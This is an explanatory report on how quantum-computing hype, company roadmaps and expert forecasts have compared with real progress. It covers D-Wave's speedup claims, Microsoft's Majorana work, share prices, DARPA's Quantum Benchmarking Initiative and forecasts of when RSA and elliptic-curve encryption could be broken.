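AI could also weaken the case for building quantum computers by helping to find a practical way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers or solve the related elliptic-curve problem. Shor's algorithm is valuable to a codebreaker only while ordinary computers can't do these things, so a practical classical attack on either problem would remove one of the field's main goals. The lattice result strengthens the case, because it gives a future quantum computer a new target if someone can make the algorithm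 practical.

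## How have hype and company roadmaps tracked real progress?

Hype has tracked technical progress badly. Quantum computing companies have announced breakthroughs that other researchers undercut within days, and share prices have risen and fallen sharply without any change in the laboratory. Roadmaps, a company's dated plans for what it will build, have a better record. Several companies met demanding hardware targets on time, although some changed what they counted.

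### D-Wave's four claims

On 13 February 2007, about 300 people came to the Computer History Museum in California to see what D-Wave called "the world's first commercially viable quantum computer". A laptop in the room sent a Sudoku puzzle, a seating plan and a molecule-matching problem to a 16-qubit annealer in Canada, which sent back answers. *Quantum computing* (Cartlidge, 2007) reports that the machine took about 100 times as long as the best classical method running on one of the company's PCs. D-Wave had raised $38 million by then, about half of it from the Canadian government, and promised a competitive 1,024-qubit version by the end of 2008.

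Doubts appeared in the first news reports. Geordie Rose, a founder of D-Wave, admitted in Scientific American's *First "Commercial" Quantum Computer Solves Sudoku Puzzles* that nothing could convince a sceptical remote user that the answers came from a quantum computer. Seth Lloyd told the magazine that the method "probably won't work" but was worth trying. Aaronson compared the machine's usefulness to a roast-beef sandwich's. By the time of *My visit to D-Wave*, the company had a 128-qubit machine that gave approximate solutions to one kind of problem. Aaronson withdrew the joke there but still asked whether the machine was ever more useful than a laptop. The chip with about 1,000 qubits came in 2015, almost seven years late.

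In May 2013, a test by a consultant to D-Wave found a newer annealer up to 3,600 times as fast as a standard optimisation program. The answer came eight months later, when Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, set out how to make such comparisons fairly. They defined the speedup for a problem of size N as

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N),

where C is the classical computing time and Q the quantum time. What matters most is whether S keeps growing with N, and two mistakes can make it seem to.

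Some of an annealer's apparent gain is just extra hardware, because it uses more of its qubits on a larger problem while a single classical processor stays the same size. Rønnow and colleagues divided by N to remove this effect. An apparent gain can also come from running the annealer too slowly on easy problems. Suppose either machine could solve a small problem in 1 microsecond and a large one in 20, but the annealer always runs for 20. From the small problem to the large one, the classical time grows 20-fold and the annealer's stays the same, so S rises 20-fold even though the annealer is never faster.

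With these corrections, Rønnow and colleagues found no evidence of a speedup on random problems that used up to 503 qubits. Their comparisons on selected subsets of problems were inconclusive, and they did not rule out a speedup on other kinds of problem.

Google researchers then designed a problem to suit D-Wave's machine. *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (Denchev and Boixo, 2015) reported that the D-Wave annealer solved it about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing, a classical method, running on one processor core. Simulated annealing changes one bit at a time and mostly accepts changes that improve the answer. The problem grouped the bits into clusters of eight, and flipping a whole cluster could improve the answer even when flipping the first few bits made it worse. Those worse intermediate answers formed a barrier where simulated annealing got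 stuck, but the D-Wave annealer could pass through it by quantum tunnelling.

A programmer who knows about the clusters can treat each one as a single unit and try all 2⁸ = 256 settings. Aaronson explained in MIT News' *3Q* that a classical program by Alex Selby exploited the clusters and beat the annealer on every case tested. He added that the task amounted to simulating the D-Wave machine, so it was no surprise that hardware costing $150 million to develop did it quickly. In *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016) found that general-purpose classical methods also outperformed the annealer, though they accepted the experiment as solid evidence of tunnelling. Google's researchers had already written in their abstract that classical methods could solve most such problems in a comparable time, but people repeated the figure of 100 million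 without that sentence.

The fourth claim was the magnet simulation described earlier, which *Science* published in March 2025. In its press release, *Beyond Classical*, D-Wave called it the first demonstration of quantum supremacy on a useful problem, and said the annealer did in minutes what would take a supercomputer nearly a million years. The million-year estimate applies to one classical technique. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) had also considered neural networks and other tensor networks, and concluded that no known method could match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time.

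D-Wave had posted a preprint of its *Science* paper a year before publication, which gave rivals time to prepare. Five days before the paper appeared, the Flatiron group posted similar calculations that took two hours on a laptop. Four days later, Mauron and Carleo (2025) reported in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* that they had simulated up to 128 qubits with errors below 7%, as accurate as the existing quantum hardware. D-Wave's shares still rose 10% on the day of the announcement, according to Scientific American's *For Quantum Computing, Pressing the Advantage Is a Risky Proposition*.

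Two predictions from that week held up poorly. Daniel Lidar, a physicist who has collaborated with D-Wave, said in Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage but some physicists are not convinced* that the quantum win would become "more and more indisputable". Carleo complained that leading journals publish claims of quantum advantage but not refutations, and expected this to happen again. *Science* published the Flatiron group's work 14 months later.

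D-Wave (2026) replied within days that its result stands. Besides the objections described earlier, it says that the Flatiron method fails on strongly coupled three-dimensional magnets. This claim rests on work by D-Wave and its collaborators, who used their own quantum processor as the reference. Even if the claim is correct, other classical methods might still work.

The rebuttal did not hurt the share price. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes market news, reported that D-Wave's shares had risen nearly 50% in two days before falling 5.4% on 26 May, the day of the company's reply. New federal money probably mattered more to investors than tensor networks did. Ars Technica's *D-Wave shows off its new entry in quantum computing race* (2026) describes how D-Wave has also begun to develop gate-based machines.

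### Microsoft's missing particle

Microsoft has spent about two decades trying to build a topological qubit, which should resist errors with little help from error-correcting codes. Theory predicts that a suitable superconducting wire can hold a pair of "Majorana zero modes", one at each end, that share a single quantum state. The qubit stores information in whether the wire contains an even or odd number of electrons, and noise at only one end cannot reveal or change it. Errors should become exponentially rarer as the wire gets longer. A computer built from topological qubits would need far fewer physical qubits for each logical one.

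In March 2018 a team led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who worked for Microsoft in Delft, the Netherlands, reported in *Nature* a strong sign of these modes. When the team varied a wire's settings, its electrical conductance levelled off at exactly the value theory predicts. That year a Microsoft executive told the BBC that the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years.

Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, asked for the underlying data and found that the paper had left out measurements that weakened its conclusion. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". A panel of outside experts found no intent to deceive and concluded that the researchers had been "caught up in the excitement of the moment". The correction took three years, compared with days for D-Wave's 2025 claim. Anyone with a computer could try to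 match D-Wave's simulation, but finding the problem with the Delft paper required its unpublished measurements.

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip with eight topological qubits, and said that a useful quantum computer was now years away rather than decades. The accompanying *Nature* paper described only a fast way to tell whether a wire holds an even or odd number of electrons, and ordinary electron states could also explain its measurements. The journal's editors wrote in the published review file that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes". The physicist Henry Legg also argued that Microsoft's test for whether a device is topological gives different results depending on the range of data chosen. Microsoft rejects his criticism.

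In July 2025 Microsoft reported making both kinds of measurement that a qubit needs on one device. The result of one lasted 12.4 milliseconds, but the result of the other lasted only 14.5 microseconds, about 850 times less. The shorter time limits the qubit, and ordinary superconducting qubits on Google's Willow chip last longer than that. Stronger evidence that the modes are real would be a qubit whose errors fall exponentially as the wires get longer, or a gate that works only if the modes exist. Government evaluators, who can examine unpublished work, have nevertheless kept Microsoft in the last stage of the programme described at the end of this section.

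### What moved the share prices

IonQ became the first publicly traded company devoted to quantum computing in October 2021, when it merged with a shell company already listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Rigetti, which makes superconducting chips, followed in March 2022 and D-Wave that August. Companies that list this way usually publish long-range projections, which makes it easy to compare their plans with their results. Rigetti planned a 1,000-qubit machine for 2024 and a 4,000-qubit one for 2026. At the end of 2024, its newest chip had 84 qubits, yet the company's shares had risen about fifteenfold that year.

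The table lists two measures of enthusiasm alongside the experiments. The investment figures come from McKinsey's annual *Quantum Technology Monitor* and cover start-ups in all quantum technologies.

| Year | Experiments | Investment in start-ups | IonQ share price at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IBM's 127-qubit chip | $2.3 billion | $16.70 |
| 2022 | IBM's 433-qubit chip | $2.4 billion | $3.45 |
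| 2023 | Google's larger code slightly beats its smaller one; Harvard's 48 logical qubits | $1.7 billion | $12.39 |
| 2024 | Google's code gets clearly below the threshold | $2.0 billion | $41.77 |

IonQ's shares lost 79% of their value in 2022, when technology shares fell generally but quantum hardware kept improving. In 2023, the best year for error correction up to that point, its shares more than tripled, but investment in quantum start-ups fell by over a quarter. McKinsey later revised the 2023 investment figure down to $1.3 billion, which makes the fall steeper. If IonQ's share price and start-up investment both reflected technical progress, they should have moved in the same direction.

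Google's below-threshold experiment allows a sharper test of whether share prices followed technical progress, because the result was publicised twice. The team posted the paper in late August 2024, when IonQ traded at $7 or $8, and the price barely moved in the following weeks. By the end of November it had risen about fivefold, with no comparable experiment to explain it. On 9 December, more than three months after the paper appeared, Google publicised the same result when it launched the Willow chip, and Rigetti's shares rose about fivefold that month. Neither IonQ nor Rigetti had taken part in the work.

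One remark then reversed much of the rise. On 7 January 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told financial analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. The next day shares in IonQ fell 39%, Rigetti 45% and D-Wave 36%. Huang had presented no new evidence. In March he invited quantum executives to an Nvidia event to explain why he was wrong, and in June he said the field was reaching an "inflection point". Most of the shares passed their January highs later that year.

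Aaronson argued at the end of 2025 that the companies working on the real technical problems and those that had optimised for selling shares were "almost entirely disjoint". His main example was IonQ, then valued at $17 billion. He accused it of telling governments that quantum computers, unlike AI, won't hallucinate because they are deterministic, although a quantum computer's output is usually random. He also wrote that IonQ's hardware lagged well behind that of its direct competitor, Quantinuum, and that IonQ got more attention because of its marketing and early stock-market listing.

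The two groups have since become harder to separate. In 2025 IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a British company, for about $1.1 billion, nearly all in IonQ shares. Aaronson himself counts Oxford Ionics among the companies with the most impressive recent demonstrations. A company with a high share price can therefore buy real technology, whether or not its own work justified that price.

### Five roadmaps

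| Company | Earlier target | What happened | Target for the end of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Met all three on time | 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates in 2029 |
| Google | Quantum supremacy by the end of 2017 | Claimed in October 2019 | A useful error-corrected machine in 2029 |
| IonQ | 64 "algorithmic qubits" in 2025 | Met, under a new definition | 1,600 logical qubits in 2028 |
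| Quantinuum | Tenfold growth in "quantum volume" every year from 2020 to 2025 | Met every year | Hundreds of logical qubits in 2029 |
| PsiQuantum | A million-qubit machine by about 2025 | Missed | Large machines in Brisbane in 2027 and Chicago in 2028 |

IBM promoted quantum volume before it promoted qubit counts. To measure quantum volume, a team runs random circuits that have as many layers of gates as they have qubits. If n is the largest number of qubits at which the machine still does well enough, its quantum volume is 2ⁿ. The measure is meant to give a low score to a chip with many poor qubits. In 2019 IBM said it aimed to double its quantum volume every year, but its 2020 roadmap set targets for the number of physical qubits instead, and the company met them all.

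The 1,121-qubit chip, Condor, also showed that qubit count alone is a poor measure of progress. IBM launched it in December 2023 together with Heron, a 133-qubit chip with much lower error rates, and built its later machines around Heron. A 2022 version of the roadmap had promised more than 4,000 qubits in 2025, but the chips IBM presented that year had about 120. By then IBM was measuring progress by the number of gates a machine could run, and it had met its 2024 target of 5,000. The change made scientific sense, since more qubits at the old error rates would have been of little use, but it also removed a target that IBM would have missed by a wide margin.

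**Google** was almost two years late with quantum supremacy, and the claim ran into the problems described in the previous section. Its later roadmap defines six steps by the number of physical qubits and the logical error rate, and Google has not replaced these with easier measures. It reached the second step, a prototype logical qubit, in 2023. The third step requires a logical qubit made from about 1,000 physical ones that fails once in a million rounds, and the roadmap gives its date only as "2025+". Google's 2024 chip failed about 1,400 times as often. Google can't miss a deadline on steps without firm dates, so for now only its claim about 2029 could prove wrong.

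**IonQ** met its 2025 target of 64 algorithmic qubits three months early, but it had redefined the unit since introducing it in 2020. Originally, a machine without error correction had n algorithmic qubits if its quantum volume was 2ⁿ. In 2022 IonQ changed the number to the size at which a machine passes a set of small test algorithms. Under the original definition, 64 algorithmic qubits would mean a quantum volume of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The highest figure anyone had published by the time IonQ met its target was Quantinuum's 2²⁵, about 34 million. Quantinuum has also complained that the new test lets a company raise its score by processing the results afterwards. Quantinuum is a competitor, but IonQ's own documents show the change of definition.

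Under the 2020 plan, IonQ was also to be using error correction by 2025, with 16 physical qubits for each corrected one, but the machine that scored 64 ran without it. IonQ's current roadmap sets targets in physical and logical qubits, including two million physical qubits in 2030, compared with about 100 in the machine it had in 2025.

**Quantinuum** has the best record of meeting its targets. In March 2020, its predecessor at Honeywell promised to multiply quantum volume by ten every year for five years. Starting from 64, that required 6.4 million, and Quantinuum had reached about 8.4 million by May 2025. The company kept the same measure and delivered Helios in 2025 as planned, with two more qubits than its roadmap called for.

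Still, quantum volume makes progress look faster than it was. A rise from 64 to 8.4 million means that n, the number of both qubits and layers in the largest square circuit a machine can run reliably, rose from 6 to 23. The circuit's size, measured as qubits times layers, grew about 15-fold, from 36 to 529, while the advertised quantum volume grew 131,000-fold.

**PsiQuantum**, which uses photons, has always said that small machines are of no use and that it would go straight to about a million physical qubits. Its measure of progress therefore never changed, but outsiders had nothing to check along the way. In early 2025 it published good results for individual components, including a two-qubit operation that worked with 99.2% accuracy, but not for a complete computer. Its 2025 target date passed, and governments kept funding it. In October 2026 the US Department of War announced a conditional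 loan of $150 million to the company, according to Newsroom America.

Companies have generally been good at predicting how many components they could build in the next two or three years, and poor at predicting when a machine would do something new. The targets for 2028 and 2029 are of the second kind. IBM's plan for 2029 requires 100 million gates on error-corrected logical qubits. The experiment it promoted in 2026 had 2,415 two-qubit operations, and nearly all of its runs were discarded. The earlier roadmaps included nothing like an increase of about 40,000-fold in three years, so IBM's record of meeting them is weak evidence that it will meet the 2029 target.

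Recent hardware is better evidence. Aaronson says he takes such roadmaps more seriously because of progress in 2025, when by his account several types of machine got their two-qubit gate error rates below 0.1%. Amazon and QuEra have joined the companies with 2028 targets, in their case for useful error-corrected computing. Ars Technica called that date "remarkably soon" and said many people in the field expect to wait another five to ten years.

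### DARPA's test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. No company can meet that standard by redefining a qubit. DARPA divides the work into three stages:

- **Stage A** lasts six months and pays up to $1 million. The company describes a complete machine and argues that it could plausibly be built soon.
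- **Stage B** lasts a year and pays up to $15 million. Evaluators examine the research plan, its risks and the prototypes it would need.
- **Stage C** pays up to $300 million. A government team tests components, subsystems and algorithms to see whether the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended.

DARPA (2025) named 16 of the first entrants to its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in April 2025. By that November, 11 companies had reached Stage B, according to *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (Washington Technology, 2025). Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already entered Stage C, the final phase, through an earlier pilot programme. Atom Computing, the Australian company Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them on 7 October 2026. The programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, said Stage C "is where we begin moving from plans to proof",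 as quoted in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026).

So no company had passed the test as of that month. The six in Stage C had persuaded experts that their plans deserved a much more expensive examination. The stages are also not a ranking. Quantinuum, whose machine had the lowest logical error rate of those compared earlier, was in Stage B, and Google, which had joined Stage A only in September 2025, was still there.

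DARPA's list partly supports Aaronson's division of the industry. Rigetti was in Stage A in 2025 but had no active contract by October 2026, and D-Wave appears on neither list. Both facts fit his view, although the list also leaves out companies that are between contracts. IonQ's place in Stage C is evidence against his view, because government experts who had spent more than a year on its plans thought them worth testing in hardware, regardless of what its salespeople had told other parts of the government. IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, which had entered Stage A separately, may have helped it advance.

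DARPA estimates that at least one company will more likely than not succeed by 2033, reasoning that different technologies face different obstacles. If that makes the companies' attempts independent, six attempts with an 11% chance each would give an even chance of at least one success.

But all of the attempts depend on error correction continuing to work at sizes nobody has tried. They also need customers with problems worth more than the machine costs, and nobody has yet shown a quantum advantage on a commercially valuable problem. If such problems turn out to be scarce, all six companies could build machines that work and still fail the test. DARPA itself also has to judge what the computations are worth, and outsiders will find that judgement much harder to check than a qubit count.

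## What did forecasters predict, and how have they done?

DARPA's estimate for 2033 is one of many dated forecasts about quantum computers, most of which can't be scored yet because their dates haven't arrived. The oldest official goals were met years late. The accuracy of a statistical forecast from 2020 depends on how its first milestone is interpreted. The field either reached it more than a year earlier than the forecast allowed or is still far from it.

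### A roadmap for 2007 and 2012

In January 2002 a panel of physicists and computer scientists met in La Jolla, California, to set goals for the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for US intelligence agencies. ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) is the second edition of the panel's plan. The panel wanted gates and error correction to be good enough by 2007 for researchers to judge reliably whether quantum computers could be made much larger. It also wanted there to be machines by 2012 on which computer scientists could test designs and algorithms, including a quantum system too complex for classical computers to simulate.

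The panel called this "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but added that it was attainable if the field kept its momentum. That belief can fairly be judged, and it was too optimistic. In the data Sevilla and Riedel later collected, no machine had a gate error rate below the surface code's 1% threshold until 2014. Small programmable machines with tens of qubits became available in 2017. Google first claimed to have passed the limits of classical simulation in October 2019, though classical computers later matched that experiment. The ten-year goal therefore took 15 to 18 years, depending on which part is counted.

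In 2004 the panel considered whether recent progress justified a more ambitious goal for 2012. It decided against one because nobody could yet tell which type of hardware would work best, and a more demanding schedule might have pushed funding towards the wrong type.

### The National Academies decline to give a date

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2019) were much more careful in *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects*. Their committee thought it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a decade, but said it was too early to predict when a scalable quantum computer would arrive.

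The committee based its forecast on how far the machines of 2018 were from being able to break codes. Breaking even 1,024-bit RSA keys would require a machine more than 100,000 times larger, with error rates about 100 times lower. The forecast has held for seven of its ten years. In 2026, Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* still described quantum computers as too small and error-prone for codebreaking.

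The committee's reasoning about money has held up less well. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades because each generation earned enough to pay for the next. The committee argued that quantum computing would need a similar cycle, and that to start it, someone would have to develop commercial uses for machines without error correction by the early 2020s. Nobody has demonstrated such a use, but start-ups kept raising about $2 billion a year, and governments added more. The committee had partly allowed for this, saying that government money might be needed if early machines did not sell.

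### Seven years of expert surveys

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation, has surveyed specialists every year since 2019. It asks how likely it is that, by each of several deadlines, someone will have built a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. Each expert picks a range for each deadline, such as 30% to 70%. The survey report then gives two averages, one of the tops of the ranges and one of the bottoms.

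The higher average for the chance within ten years rose from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023). It was 34% in 2024. The newest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2025), puts the chance at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. PostQuantum's review of the survey, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), notes that these ten-year figures are the highest in the series and that the lower average doubled in a year, from 14% to 28%.

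The change looks much smaller when measured by the share of experts who expect such a machine within about ten years. Sevilla and Riedel report that 22.7% of the experts in the 2019 survey thought it at least likely by 2030, and half thought so for 2035. In the newest survey, six of 26 experts, or 23%, gave it more than a 70% chance within ten years, and 58% thought it at least likely within fifteen. The ten-year share has hardly changed in six years, so these experts' expected date has moved back by almost six years.

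Mosca and Piani acknowledge that the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. Their explanation, which may be right, is that estimates dipped in 2022 and 2023, when venture capital became scarce after the pandemic, and that recent breakthroughs have sped up the recovery.

The number of respondents has also fallen, from 37 in 2023 to 26, none of them based in China. PostQuantum warns that two or three people changing their answers could move the headline figure noticeably. This is only partly right. An expert who moves up from the range ending at 30% to the one ending at 70% adds 40 points to one answer in 26, which raises the higher average by about 1.5 points. Ten experts would have to make that move to produce the 15-point jump of the last year. But the panel's membership changes between surveys, so some of the jump could come from who answered.

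People on both sides of this discussion have something to sell. The Global Risk Institute's survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), discloses that its authors work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe security products. PostQuantum's author runs a consultancy in the same business and promotes his own method of tracking progress as an alternative.

The survey's question about breaking RSA-2048 within 24 hours has become outdated. When the survey began, the leading design for doing this took about eight hours, but the smaller designs published since take days or months. A single machine built to Gidney's 2025 design could read RSA-protected messages but would miss the 24-hour limit. The survey also leaves out elliptic-curve encryption, which should be easier to break. An expert who answers the question as asked will therefore give a later date than one who is thinking about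 when encryption stops being safe.

### Extrapolating the records

Sevilla and Riedel wanted a forecast that did not depend on opinion. They collected published reports of quantum computers from 2003 to mid-2020. Of these, 52 included a qubit count, and 40 of those also included a gate error rate. Their main forecast used 39 reports of superconducting machines from 2007 onwards.

They kept only the reports that set a new record for the highest qubit count or the lowest error rate. For each measure, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the records over time, which assumes that qubit counts grow and error rates fall, each by a constant percentage every year. They then extended both lines into the future and combined them in a single score.

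The forecasters estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program drew 39 reports at random from the original 39, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then picked out the records and fitted the lines again. It did this 1,000 times, producing 1,000 dates for each milestone, and the middle 90% of those dates formed the forecast's range. A typical draw contained 11 record qubit counts but only six record error rates, so the error-rate half of the forecast depends on about six points.

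The combined score is the number of "generalized logical qubits". It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and allows fractions, so that it can rate machines too small to hold even one. Two approximations go into it. A logical qubit of code distance d takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits, and its error rate is

p_L ≈ √10 · p · (p / p_th)^((d−1)/2),

where p is the gate error rate and p_th is the threshold, taken as 1%. Solving the second formula for d and putting the answer into the first gives the score of a machine with N physical qubits:

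score = N / [1 + 4 · log(√10 · p / p_L) / log(p_th / p)]².

The square of the bracketed term is the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. Sevilla and Riedel set p_L, the acceptable logical error rate, at 10⁻¹⁸.

They chose two milestones, a score of 1 for proof-of-concept fault tolerance and a score of 4,100 for a machine that can break RSA-2048.

| Milestone | 5% of dates fall before | Median | 95% fall before |
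|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Score of 4,100 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel presented their forecast as a soft upper limit on the speed of progress. It combines the best qubit count with the best error rate, even when they come from different machines, although the data suggested that builders sacrifice one to improve the other. It also assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially, which they considered doubtful. The forecast's ranges don't account for the chance that a trend breaks, and Sevilla and Riedel cited a study that found a sharp break in about a third of 37 technology trends. They said the results did not exactly match their own beliefs.

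The predicted dates depended heavily on which data were used. Using every report instead of only the records gave a far later forecast, and starting the data in 2014, when superconducting machines first had more than two qubits, gave a much earlier one. In a test on past years, the method's 90% ranges missed the true score once in ten attempts, as they should. But the ranges were wide; the one for 2019, calculated from data up to 2018, ran from 0.0013 to 0.080, and the true record was 0.0063.

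### Scoring the forecast with Willow

One test is Google's Willow chip, which had 105 qubits and a gate error rate of about 0.3% when Google used it in 2024 to show that a larger code makes a logical qubit more reliable. At that error rate, the first logarithm in the formula is 15.98 and the second is 0.523. Their ratio is 30.6, so the bracket is 123 and its square is about 15,200. Dividing 105 by 15,200 gives a score of 0.007. At an error rate of 0.33%, the score is 0.006.

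By this measure Willow was less than a hundredth of the way to the first milestone, and about level with the record from 2019. Later machines score higher. IBM's Heron, with 156 qubits and an error rate of 0.12%, scores 0.033. Quantinuum's Helios scores 0.030, but it uses ions, and the forecast covers only superconducting machines. The forecast tracks the records for qubit count and error rate separately, so one could also combine the 1,121 qubits of IBM's Condor with Heron's error rate. That gives 0.24, but nobody has built such a machine.

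In words, however, the milestone looks very different. Sevilla and Riedel describe the first step towards fault tolerance as "proof-of-concept quantum error correction". Willow demonstrated that in August 2024, more than a year before the date they considered 95% safe. (Their conclusion gives that date as 2024 instead of 2026, apparently by mistake. Willow would not have beaten it.)

Almost all of the disagreement comes from p_L, the logical error rate that the formula assumes. A score of 1 requires a logical qubit that fails once in 10¹⁸ operations, which is enough for an extremely long computation. Willow's failed about once in 700 rounds. With p_L set to Willow's error rate, the formula gives the chip a score between 1.5 and 2, which agrees reasonably well with the single logical qubit that Google made. The formula also assumes a layout that uses about twice as many physical qubits as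 Google's, but correcting this would only double the original score.

On a third reading, superconducting machines have not clearly reached the milestone, and the forecast is still open. The milestone in the abstract is fault-tolerant "computation", and Willow's logical qubit only stored information. Quantinuum's universal computation of December 2026 would be a better match, but it used ions rather than superconducting qubits.

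The hardware trend has not been refuted, but the label "fault tolerance" was misleading. Readers who remembered only "fault tolerance, probably around 2030" would have been surprised in 2024, but those who remembered the formula would not, because it referred to a chip with about 4,000 qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, which does not exist yet.

### A target that moved

The second milestone has a different weakness. Sevilla and Riedel projected the hardware forward by three decades but left the requirement fixed at 4,100 logical qubits, although better algorithms had for years been reducing the resources needed. They took that figure from a 2016 circuit that factors an n-bit number with 2n + 2 logical qubits, or 4,098 for RSA-2048.

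Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits. If the score grew by a constant percentage each year from 1 in early 2030 to 4,100 in early 2050, it would pass 1,400 in mid-2047, so changing only the number of qubits required makes the date only about two and a half years earlier.

But Gidney also found ways to store idle qubits using fewer physical qubits, and he accepts a much higher logical error rate than 10⁻¹⁸. His machine needs about 900,000 physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1%. Sevilla and Riedel's formula gives it a score of about 230, compared with the 4,100 they thought necessary. On the same steady path, their median forecast would reach 230 in early 2043, seven years earlier than their original median date, with no change in their view of the hardware. This conversion is rough because the score would not grow at a perfectly steady rate. Designs that need even fewer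 qubits would bring the date closer if their assumptions hold.

### The disagreement in 2026

A newer model lets the target move. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, estimate when a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. Their simulation draws thousands of random combinations of three quantities:

- The number of physical qubits in the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years.
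- The number needed halves every 4 to 20 years.
- Once a machine has enough qubits, its builders need another 2 to 12 years to make it work reliably.

The results centre on about 2052, while the Global Risk Institute's surveys centre on 2038 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber weight the two equally and get a one in six chance that the machine arrives by 2035, about 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. They warn against quoting the median of 2046 because it falls between the two groups of dates, when the machine's arrival is not especially likely according to either source.

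The figure for 2035 depends heavily on the weights, rising from 8% if the surveys count for a quarter of the total to 24% if they count for three-quarters. If the blend is a simple weighted average, the surveys alone give about 32% and the hardware simulation alone gives about zero. The simulation's inputs also imply a chance near zero. Google's elliptic-curve design needs roughly 450 times as many qubits as the best machines of 2026 have. Even with the fastest allowed value for all three quantities, closing that gap and making the machine work would take until the second half of 2035. The one-in-six figure is therefore the survey result cut in half, and it adds little independent evidence about the next nine years.

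The simulation may also assume too slow a pace. Even in its fastest case, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halves every four years. Between 2012 and 2025, it halved about three times as fast. That trend cannot last, but four years is still a cautious assumption.

Some people close to the hardware expect a machine much sooner. In November 2025, Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing: too much to handle!* that it was "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. Investors spread the remark widely. Two weeks later he explained that factoring 15 fault-tolerantly would be enough, and that by "a live possibility" he meant less than a probability, only that "I'm not confident this won't happen."

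In the same post, Aaronson said nobody should be almost certain that quantum computers will break 2,048-bit encryption within three to five years, or that today's encryption will stay safe for five years.

On 29 April 2026, Aaronson reported in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a machine able to break deployed encryption "ought to be possible by around 2029". He trusts their judgement more than his own, but added that they might be too optimistic. He did not name them or say how many there were. "Possible" is also weaker than "expected", since a machine can be possible without anyone having paid for it.

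A codebreaking machine by 2029 would require faster growth than either statistical model assumes, with no loss of accuracy. Google's design has 500,000 qubits, about 12 doublings from Willow's 105, so reaching it by the end of 2029 would take a doubling every three months. The 26,000-atom design is about six doublings from the largest neutral-atom computer, which would take a doubling every six months. IBM's chips grew almost that quickly between 2021 and 2023, but the largest was not the most accurate.

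It is still possible. The models assume smooth growth, whereas the people Aaronson spoke to may know of plans to link many modules together or to build one very large machine. Working on those plans may also bias them. Outsiders cannot check which of these matters more. In the latest survey, most of the experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could change the timeline by two years or more.

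Gidney confidently forecast a logical-qubit error rate of 10⁻¹² before 2030, but this is of limited use for predicting codebreaking because it doesn't cover the number of logical qubits. A group could reach that error rate with a handful of logical qubits and still be far from the about 1,200 that codebreaking requires.

At the other extreme, Leonid Levin, a founder of computational complexity theory, considers quantum computing a hoax. He repeated this view when he wrote to congratulate Aaronson on being elected to the National Academy of Sciences, and said that 25 years of experiments had not changed his mind.

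### The scorecard

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARDA panel, 2002–2004 | By 2007, the potential for larger machines "could be reliably assessed" | Missed, by about seven years or more |
| ARDA panel, 2002–2004 | By 2012, a system "beyond the capability of classical computers to simulate" | Missed; first claimed in 2019 |
| National Academies, 2019 | Breaking RSA-2048 "within the next decade" is "highly unexpected" | Correct so far, three years left |
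| Global Risk Institute survey, 2019 | 22.7% of experts think breaking RSA-2048 likely by 2030, and 50% by 2035 | Open |
| Sevilla and Riedel, 2020 | Proof-of-concept fault tolerance "unlikely (<5% confidence) to be exhibited before 2026" | Wrong if storing one logical qubit counts; correct by their formula |
| Sevilla and Riedel, 2020 | Machines that can factor RSA-2048 "unlikely (<5% confidence) to exist before 2039" | Open |
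| Aaronson, November 2025 | "A live possibility" of fault-tolerant Shor's algorithm before the 2028 election | Open |
| Gidney, December 2025 | ">90% chance" of 10⁻¹² errors per logical operation before 2030 | Open; the best distance-7 result is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per round |
| Mosca and Piani, 2025 survey | A codebreaking machine "quite possible (28-49%) within the next 10 years" | Open |
| Experts cited by Aaronson, April 2026 | A codebreaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029" | Open |
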